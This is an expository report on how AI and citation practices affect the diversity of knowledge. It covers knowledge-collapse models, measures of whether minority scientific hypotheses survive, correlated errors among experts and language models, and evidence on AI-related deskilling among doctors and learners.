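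AI Overviews were also less consistent. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, the overlap in sources was 66% for AI Overviews and 78% for ordinary search. This makes a source harder to find again, but it may also expose the public as a whole to more sources than any single answer suggests.

### Feedback over time

A small loss of diversity could grow if people learn from AI systems and AI companies then train new models on what those people write. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025) models the first half of this loop. People choose between traditional research, which draws on the full range of knowledge, and a cheaper AI tool, which mostly returns common ideas. Each person saves effort, but rare ideas gradually drop out of what the public knows. In the default version, making AI 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth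 than they were without the discount. Collapse isn't inevitable in the model, since people who realise that rare ideas are valuable can still look for them.

The conclusion depends on how much AI tools leave out. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that newer models leave out less, which would slow the collapse, though search still offered more than the models did.

Rare views can disappear even if no model is biased against them. Suppose 2 of 200 texts express a dissenting view, and each new model is trained on 200 texts drawn at random from the previous model's output. The chance that the view is missing is about 13% after one round and about 70% after ten, because the number of dissenting texts changes randomly each round and can't recover once it reaches zero. New writing by people could bring the view back, but only if it gets into the training data.

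*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, then learn them again from what those users write, so that even false beliefs can become entrenched. The paper tests this idea with simulated agents and logs of real conversations with GPT models. In the logs, diversity dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so the logs can't establish that feedback caused the drops.

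AI can also make a body of text look more diverse. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, simulated AI agents that rewrote Danish press stories, using 104,761 articles from 2022. Danish papers print a lot of news-agency material, so their coverage was already fairly uniform. Rewriting single articles made it more diverse, but the same instructions made coverage less diverse in a second, more varied set of articles.

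The increase didn't give readers more information. When one of the models rewrote an article, it left out the names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human journalists did when adapting the same sources. If the eight small papers in the earlier example each used an AI system to rewrite the wire service's story, a measure based on text similarity would count them as partly separate sources, even though none had done any new reporting.

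Using several models may slow the loss. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, trained small language models on Wikipedia text, then retrained them on their own output for ten rounds. In some runs, one model learned from all the text. In others, they divided the same amount of text among 2, 4 or 16 models, then pooled the models' output after each round and divided it among them again. They scored the models on how well they predicted real Wikipedia text.

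A single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of four models had the best average over all ten rounds. The group of sixteen started badly and then improved. When one experiment was extended to twenty rounds, the best number of models continued to rise. Single-model systems collapsed more severely when the model was larger. Adding 10% of the original text in each round helped, but using several models helped more.

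The models in the main experiment had about 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the largest commercial models probably have thousands of times as many. Predicting Wikipedia text is also only a rough proxy for preserving minority views. Hodel and West measured each group's diversity by its effective number of models, which equaled the number of models in the group (1, 2, 4 or 16) because they all had equal weight. That number would stay the same no matter how alike the models became. A diversity measure for commercial chatbots needs to include disparity, or how much the models differ, because four companies whose models learn from nearly the same text may provide little more protection than one.

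## Can we tell whether minority hypotheses survive in science?

A position that drops out of chatbots' answers may still have defenders among scientists, who could revive it if it turned out to be right. Disagreements in science are also better documented than those in most of public life. Researchers publish their evidence, cite the papers they rely on or dispute, and name the agencies that funded them. A patient reader could use these records to check whether a minority hypothesis survives, but would first have to define survival.

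### Signs of life

Signs that a minority hypothesis survives include scientists citing it, testing it, getting grants to study it, and being able to defend it against a well-informed critic. These signs often appear together, but a hypothesis can show some without the others.

Scientists have repeatedly cited and tested the hypothesis that the MMR vaccine causes autism, though very few of them believe it. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, describe research on autism and vaccines as stuck responding to irrelevant criticism from outside the field. A citation count would therefore overstate the hypothesis's support among scientists. Conversely, a retired chemist may be able to defend a theory that no journal has mentioned in thirty years, and no database will record the loss of that ability when the chemist dies.

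Whether an idea looks neglected can depend on which kind of citation is counted. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured how long each of about 853,000 papers waited for recognition, once using citations in other papers and once using citations in patents. The two delays had a correlation of only 0.09. Inventors may therefore be using an idea that scientists have neglected for decades, or the other way round.

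Grants and publications can also diverge, since researchers may keep publishing after their funding ends. In a dissertation on collapsed research subfields, Kang tracks new grants separately from authors' later output. But most large studies use citations and the sentences around them, which are easier to collect but reveal little about whether anyone could still defend a hypothesis.

### Divided citation networks

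In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to detect disagreement from citations, without reading the papers. If scientists are split over whether a chemical causes cancer, each camp will probably cite its own members more than its opponents. As the camps come to agree, this division in the citations should fade.

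The method uses modularity, a measure of how well a network divides into groups:

Q = Σ [L꜀/L − (d꜀/2L)²], summed over all groups c

L is the number of citations in the network, and L꜀ is the number that link two papers in group c. Each citation has two ends, one at each paper, and d꜀ is the number of ends in group c. The formula compares the share of citations that stay inside groups with the share expected if citations linked papers at random. Software tries many ways of grouping the papers and keeps one with a high Q.

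For two camps of equal size, Q is the share of citations that stay inside a camp, minus 0.5. If nobody cites the other side, Q is 0.5. If 55% of citations stay inside a camp, Q is 0.05. *Clusters*, a set of university lecture slides on the method, uses 0.5 to illustrate rivalry and 0.05 to illustrate consensus.

Shwed and Bearman tried the method on six questions that scientists now consider settled, including whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it doesn't). According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, divisions within the network mattered less as consensus formed. Shwed and Bearman also studied whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, which they treated as contested questions. Climate researchers quickly moved from recent answers to new questions, while smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning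 to old ones.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats every citation as friendly and a lack of citations as disagreement. A scientist who cites a rival to attack them would therefore make the network look more united. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the groups were for. They added that sorting citations into friendly and hostile ones requires expert judgement, which they had designed the method to avoid. Avoiding that judgement helps researchers study a controversy without taking sides, but it makes the scores hard to interpret.

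Changes that have nothing to do with belief can also move the score. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking articles that had references in common. Modularity generally rose, then dropped sharply in both journals in the late 1990s, after they began to label articles by discipline. The labels are unlikely to have made HIV researchers suddenly agree. Specialisation, in contrast, raises modularity. Four equal groups that never cite each other have a Q of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for two such groups, even if the four work on different questions and have nothing to disagree about.

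The method is also weakest when the minority is small. Suppose a camp with 5% of the citations is completely cut off from the other 95%. Splitting the network into these two camps gives a Q of 1 − 0.95² − 0.05², or about 0.1, which is much closer to the slides' example of consensus than to the one of rivalry. The formula squares shares, as the HHI does, so it gives little weight to rare positions.

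### Words of disagreement

Another approach is to look for disagreement in what scientists write. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched 145 million sentences that cite other work, from nearly 4.8 million English-language papers in Elsevier journals. They counted a sentence as disagreement if it contradicted another paper, for instance by reporting that coffee doesn't cause cancer when an earlier study had found that it does. They also counted sentences that mentioned a controversy without taking a side.

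The researchers began with 13 sets of words and phrases, such as "contradict", "controversy" and "no consensus". About 3.1% of the sentences contained at least one, but many of these weren't about disagreement. They excluded phrases such as "no conflict" and "parliamentary debate", and tried requiring a second word nearby, such as "study", "theory", "method" or "result". This produced 65 searches. Two people independently judged up to 50 sentences from each search, more than 3,000 in all, so that the final count could use only phrases that reliably indicated disagreement.

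Disagreement was most common in the social sciences and humanities and least common in mathematics and computer science, with large differences among 817 narrower fields. This ranking doesn't measure epistemic health. Mathematicians can often settle a dispute with a proof, so they have less need to write about it. Fields also differ in manners, so one whose members avoid open criticism could have as many doubters as one whose members enjoy it. Comparing a field with its own past is safer, though its manners can change too.

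Unlike modularity, the method lets readers check the sentences behind a score. But written disagreement is rare. Lamers and colleagues cite Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, who found that only about 2% of more than 750,000 references in the *Journal of Immunology* were negative. In a small literature, negative references would be so few that a researcher could easily mistake the loss of the last critics for chance variation. The method also misses scientists who deal with contrary evidence by never mentioning it.

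### Contrary evidence that almost nobody cited

To find the evidence scientists don't cite, someone has to collect all the papers on a claim and check which data they cite. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, in this way. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 papers had presented this as likely or established, and it influenced which treatments researchers tested.

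Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed β amyloid or two related molecules in the disease, and 675 citations about the claim. Ten of the papers contained experimental data on whether these molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres.

Four of the ten papers supported the claim. They all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four gave good figures for how many fibres were affected. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported that two of the molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases.

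The table shows how often later work cited each group.

| Citations from | Four supportive papers | Six critical papers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers on the claim | about 201 | about 13 |
| Animal and cell studies | 31 | 1 |
| Nine funded grant proposals | 20 | 3 |

Supportive papers averaged about 50 citations each, and critical papers about two. The laboratory that produced the supportive papers never cited one of its own critical papers, although it cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data, which Greenberg says "were just ignored".

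A measure of supply would not have shown this. Six of the ten experimental papers were critical, so the effective number of positions at q = 2 is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. Weighting the papers by citations lowers it to 1.1. Counting critical citations might not have revealed the problem either. About 3% of the 675 citations were critical, slightly more than the 2% of references found to be negative in the *Journal of Immunology*, though the two studies defined criticism differently.

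Review articles did much to make the claim look better supported than it was. Greenberg counted citation paths, such as a 2005 paper citing a 2001 review that cites a 1993 experiment. If twenty papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create eighty paths without adding any data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, while the number of critical paths reached only 28. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all the paths. A scientist who relied on those reviews might have thought that dozens of teams had confirmed the claim, when the supporting data came from a single laboratory.

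Some papers also misreported what they cited. One of the six critical papers had found no β amyloid in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Others stated as fact that β amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear, citing papers that had only suggested this or hadn't mentioned it.

The same habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, apparently the most relevant ones. Eight of the nine neglected or misreported evidence. For example, two of the three citations to critical papers in the table's last row presented the paper as supportive. A reviewer who relied on these proposals would have had little reason to fund a test of the opposite view.

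Greenberg then simulated what would have happened if every supportive statement had also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers became "authorities", meaning that an algorithm like those behind search engines ranked them as influential. This result is partly built into the simulation, since adding citations to a paper tends to raise its ranking. But it suggests that a reader who followed an unbiased set of citations would have seen that the claim was still disputed.

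The study didn't test whether the claim was true. Two readers might also classify the same sentence differently, although a second investigator checked the records for 17% of the papers, including all ten with experimental data. Greenberg chose only one claim, which may be an extreme case. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a smaller bias in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Papers that reported harm to people were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that didn't.

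A criticism can also be cited without having any effect. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* gives the Hawthorne effect (the idea that people change their behaviour because researchers are watching them) and learning styles as examples of flawed claims that have lasted for decades. It argues that once such a claim is entrenched, the way scientists cite its critics tends to counteract the criticism. Researchers therefore need to read the citations as well as count them. Language models could now do much of that reading, which might make it practical to follow hundreds of claims the way Greenberg followed one.

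### Papers that wake up late

The neglected papers on β amyloid may yet find readers. Researchers use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that gets little attention for years and then suddenly becomes highly cited. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measure this with a "beauty coefficient":

B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), summed over the years from publication to the peak

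Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t, and ℓ(t) is the number the paper would have had that year if its citations had risen in a straight line from the year of publication to the peak. If a paper gets no citations for 20 years and then 40 in the next, the line rises by two a year and B is 380. If its citations instead rise by two every year, B is 0.

The papers with the highest scores often became important in a discipline other than the one they were published in. If we track a hypothesis only in its home field, we could therefore count it as dead while another field is taking it up. Ke and colleagues also note that existing models of how citations accumulate can't predict delayed recognition.

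*"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes delayed recognition as more or less rare, since well-cited papers commonly get most of their credit within three to five years. A paper's chance of later recognition also falls quickly the longer it goes with few or no citations, according to earlier work by van Raan, summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). A rule that declares a hypothesis dead after ten years without citations would therefore usually be right, but it would wrongly dismiss some ideas that later proved important.

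Researchers also can't use sleeping beauties to estimate how many good ideas science has lost. They can identify one only after it attracts attention, and a correct hypothesis that nobody rediscovers looks exactly like a wrong one. Not every sleeping beauty is a case of suppressed dissent, since some papers may have been ignored because nobody had a use for them yet.

### AI and the breadth of research

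AI tools could affect minority hypotheses earlier, by changing what scientists choose to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Most of these used older methods, such as programs that classify images.

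Another program turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects are close together. The researchers defined the "knowledge extent" of a set of papers as

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the whole set. It is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. In each discipline, they compared 1,000 random AI papers with 1,000 random papers that didn't use AI, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. AI papers had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

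The paper's abstract describes this as a 4.63% reduction in the "volume" of topics, but the formula gives a distance, which depends heavily on the one paper farthest from the centre. Suppose 1,000 papers on nuclear power lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Their knowledge extent is 0.5 whether they are spread evenly, split equally between the two ends, or all in the middle except for one at each end. The researchers also calculated entropy, which is less sensitive to a single outlier, and it was also lower for AI papers.

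Their other main result concerns engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. If n papers cite it and k pairs of them are linked by a citation,

EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Ten such papers form 45 pairs. In a sample of 590 million pairs, about 9% were linked, or about four in 45. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI research, which would leave about three. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without responding to one another. This may matter more for epistemic health than the change in extent, because scientists who don't read each other's work can't correct it.

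But comparing AI papers with other papers doesn't establish that any field shrank. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, and publishing those papers didn't remove the others. AI narrows a field only if it draws researchers away from work they would otherwise have done. Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. AI was more common in topics with plentiful data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Scientists who used AI also published three times as many papers as those who didn't and got nearly five times as many citations, which gives others a reason to follow them. Still, nobody has counted the questions with little data that scientists abandoned, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

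Papers that share a method may also look more alike than they are. If two abstracts mention a "neural network", the program may place them close together even though one is about tumours and the other about kidney failure. It would help to know whether the program clusters papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, just as closely.

The study also provides little evidence about chatbots, because only 4.8 million of the papers, about 12%, date from 2023 or later. The results for those papers point in the same direction, but the researchers call them preliminary.

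Knowledge extent also measures the range of topics, not viewpoints. A thousand papers on a thousand proteins would score higher than a thousand papers split among six rival accounts of one protein, even if every paper in the first group relied on the same unquestioned theory.

### More novel papers, fewer topics

Other studies from 2026 have mixed results. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared AI papers with others in a sample of over a million. It counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited, and a paper could be novel by combining existing knowledge in an unusual way or by introducing new phrases. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth, depending on the measure.

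Scientists who applied existing AI models had the largest gains in unusual combinations, while those who modified a model for their own problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Hao and colleagues. If a hundred teams apply the same image-recognition program to a hundred diseases, each paper may combine things that nobody has combined before, yet together the papers may cover a small part of medicine. The creativity scores also include citations, and AI papers get more citations for reasons that may have little to do with merit. Ding and colleagues measure long-run impact with ten-year citation counts, which can't yet reflect the effects of ChatGPT, released in late 2022.

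*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) supports the finding about narrowness with a larger and more varied collection of works, 227 million across 46 fields. The researchers used a language model to separate papers that use AI as a research method from papers that only discuss it, which keyword searches can't do reliably. Papers that used AI were concentrated in a few topics closely tied to computer science and conventional statistics, and they had what the researchers call an "unwarranted citation premium". But this study and Hao and colleagues' rely mainly on the same publication database, OpenAlex, so any gaps in it could affect both.

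Journals also retracted AI-supported papers at substantially higher rates, except in some fields such as computer science. This could mean that the papers contained more errors or fraud, or that other scientists checked them more closely. We can't tell which from the retraction rate alone, and the two explanations have opposite implications for epistemic health.

Funding may reinforce the narrowing. Ding and colleagues cite recent evidence that proposals written with AI are more likely to win grants from the National Institutes of Health but tend to differ less from earlier research. A minority hypothesis could then lose funding even if nobody decided to exclude it.

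### Missing null results

A minority position is often a negative claim, such as that a popular drug doesn't work or that a protein doesn't injure muscle. Such claims depend on null results, which are findings of no effect, relationship or difference. Greenberg found that even researchers who had published negative findings on β amyloid rarely cited them again, perhaps because they had nothing more to say about them.

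Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, investigated whether AI makes null results even rarer. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, gave 26 language models the puzzle each preprint addressed and its background, but not its hypotheses, and asked the models to propose hypotheses. Models that reason before answering proposed more varied ideas than those that don't. But every model proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors did, and searching the web didn't fix this.

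This is good evidence about the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, but people don't have to adopt a model's suggestions. When 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated some of the AI-generated hypotheses, they were more willing to adopt those that resembled their own. This preference could limit AI's influence, but it could also make researchers less open to unfamiliar ideas from any source.

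The researchers then searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, published from 2010 to 2025, for null claims. On average, 74% of the abstracts in medicine and 77% of those in social science contained none. These shares had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, possibly because of reforms that encourage scientists to register their plans in advance. Afterwards they rose sharply, especially in medicine, where AI use is more common.

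The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed to the rise, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate its effect. Many studies published in 2023 began before ChatGPT existed, so an early rise is unlikely to mean that scientists had stopped testing null hypotheses. They may have used AI to write abstracts that left out null results still reported in the paper. The rise could also be a measurement error, because the program that detects null claims relies on wording and might miss claims that AI-edited abstracts phrase differently. Bao and colleagues report 99.5% accuracy for the program, but that figure comes from a test on hypotheses, and abstracts may be harder to classify.

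The paper also includes a simulation in which using more AI lets a field run more studies, which reduces random error, but also makes the studies' errors more alike and removes more null results. The harm from missing null results depends on the size of the true effect. Suppose many studies measure a treatment that does nothing, their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 1, and nobody publishes an estimate below zero. The published average will be 0.8, so a useless treatment will look effective. If the true effect is 3, hiding the estimates below zero raises the average by less than 0.01.

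In one comparison, the simulated field's knowledge score was 0.76 when AI didn't suppress null results and 0.47 when it did. The gap indicates how much harm suppression could do under the model's assumptions, but it isn't evidence that suppression happens, because the researchers built suppression into the model. Clinical trial registries would allow a more direct test. Researchers register what they plan to measure before they know the results, so one could count the planned comparisons with null results that are missing from the published abstracts and check whether that number has grown since 2022.

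## How can independent expertise be measured?

In the simulation by Bao and colleagues, AI did harm partly by making the errors of different studies more alike. The same can happen to experts' errors. If a government consults 100 epidemiologists who learned from the same textbooks, use the same data and put their questions to the same chatbot, it gets far fewer than 100 independent checks. Statisticians can estimate the number with a simple method.

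### What 100 experts are worth

Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, and each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors have a variance of σ², which measures how far the estimates typically stray from the truth. Any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the experts' average is then

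[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nσ² comes from each expert's own error, and the n(n − 1)ρσ² comes from pairs of experts who tend to err together. If m experts made independent errors of the same size, their average would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes.

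| Number of experts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.3, the group is equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.26, independent experts. Adding another 900 raises the figure only to 3.33, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. This is because 70% of the variance in each expert's error is specific to that expert and averages out in a large group, while the other 30% is shared and remains however many experts are added. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 provide more independent expertise than 1,000 with a correlation of 0.3, so recruiting people with different training and data can be better than recruiting more people.

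The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also treats pooling expertise as averaging judgments, which leaves out argument. One chemist with a decisive experiment can correct 99 colleagues if they listen, but in an average the chemist has 1% of the weight.

Estimating ρ is the hard part, because it requires a record of individual judgements on questions whose answers are now known. Weather forecasters have such records, but most professions don't. The correlation must also be between errors rather than estimates, because accurate estimates will be similar even when they are made independently. Two good thermometers, for example, give nearly the same readings all year because both track the temperature.

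### When AI models make the same mistake

Researchers can compare errors much more easily among AI models than among people, because they can put thousands of questions to hundreds of models. They still have to separate shared errors from agreement on correct answers. Two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly and err independently will agree about 90% of the time just because both are right.

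In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, using results from two public leaderboards. On one, run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and the figures were 60% and 33%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no connection between them.

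Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. This matters because people mostly want to use the best models. But mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors.

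Random picking is also a low standard for comparison, because many questions have one tempting wrong option that would fool people too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for this. They gave 38 recent models ten sets of questions, five times each. For every pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then compared this with the rate they would expect from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided:

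κ = (observed rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate)

A κ of 0 means the pair shares no more errors than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs by how much their answers to other, open-ended questions differed in meaning, and κ averaged about 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs. Some shared error therefore remained after the correction, and similarity of meaning, which the Artificial Hivemind study measured, did not predict it. The correction may also remove too much. If nearly all models choose the same wrong option because they were trained on the same websites, the correction treats part of that shared mistake as expected.

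A measure based on file compression was a better predictor. Compression programs shorten text by finding repeated patterns, so two models probably build sentences similarly if their answers compress much better together than separately. After an adjustment for character frequency, κ was 0.17 for the pairs most alike on this measure and 0.09 for the least alike. This is only an association within one group of models, but it suggests that someone who wants a second opinion shouldn't choose a chatbot just because it seems to say different things.

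*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) directly measured the correlation between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 prediction questions. The average was 0.77, so by the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, since the human range comes from earlier research on different questions. Unpredictable events also raise the correlation. If two forecasters both give a 60% chance to something that then happens, they have identical errors of 40 points, though neither may have made a mistake.

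Shared errors limit the benefit of polling several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. The paper also notes that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random on a question with four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

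Using one model to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. They also simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all, compared with 0.3% if each employer had ranked them at random. Those applicants therefore had far fewer than 20 independent chances, though some may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error.

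### Doctors without the software

To correct errors that AI models share, people must still be able to judge without AI. Colonoscopy is one of the few areas where researchers have tested this ability, because doctors already track their adenoma detection rate. This is the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. The software was on for some dates and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas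 in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, though the difference from 28.4% could be due to chance.

The clinics became busier as well as adopting AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection rates. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience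 could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The two clinics with the highest earlier detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offered a more favourable interpretation. Doctors who rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. In their reply, three of the original researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

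Later studies have mostly been reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted the colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
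|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the researchers took the software away. But the margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary, which would fit Osmani's idea about habits.

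A three-year study at a Japanese hospital is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. The hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). The study included 53 doctors and wasn't randomised (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI has made experienced doctors worse is therefore thin, but few researchers have looked outside colonoscopy.

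### Learners and other professions

AI could also reduce expertise by keeping learners from acquiring a skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with opposite results. In one, professional software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. In another, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain ideas. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

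Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 fraction problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 74%. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI helped weak participants reach that threshold. In a second trial, they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap was smaller (71% to 77%). The group without AI had also just practised 11 problems unaided, so the gap may reflect missed practice more than lost ability. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants weren't professionals.

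Results for serious programmers are mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a practice pattern that may reflect reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement, but this association did not appear among users linked to elite contests. Contestants have to perform without AI, so these contests may select people who used it to learn.

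Performance with AI help is a poor guide to which learners can do well without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who asked AI for help did worse once they no longer had it, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone.

### Free universities

Experts who can judge for themselves are of little use as a check if they can't say what they think. The Academic Freedom Index measures this freedom at universities. The V-Dem Institute and Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg produce it from expert ratings of five things: freedom to research and teach, freedom to exchange and publish findings, universities' autonomy, campus integrity, and freedom of academic and cultural expression.

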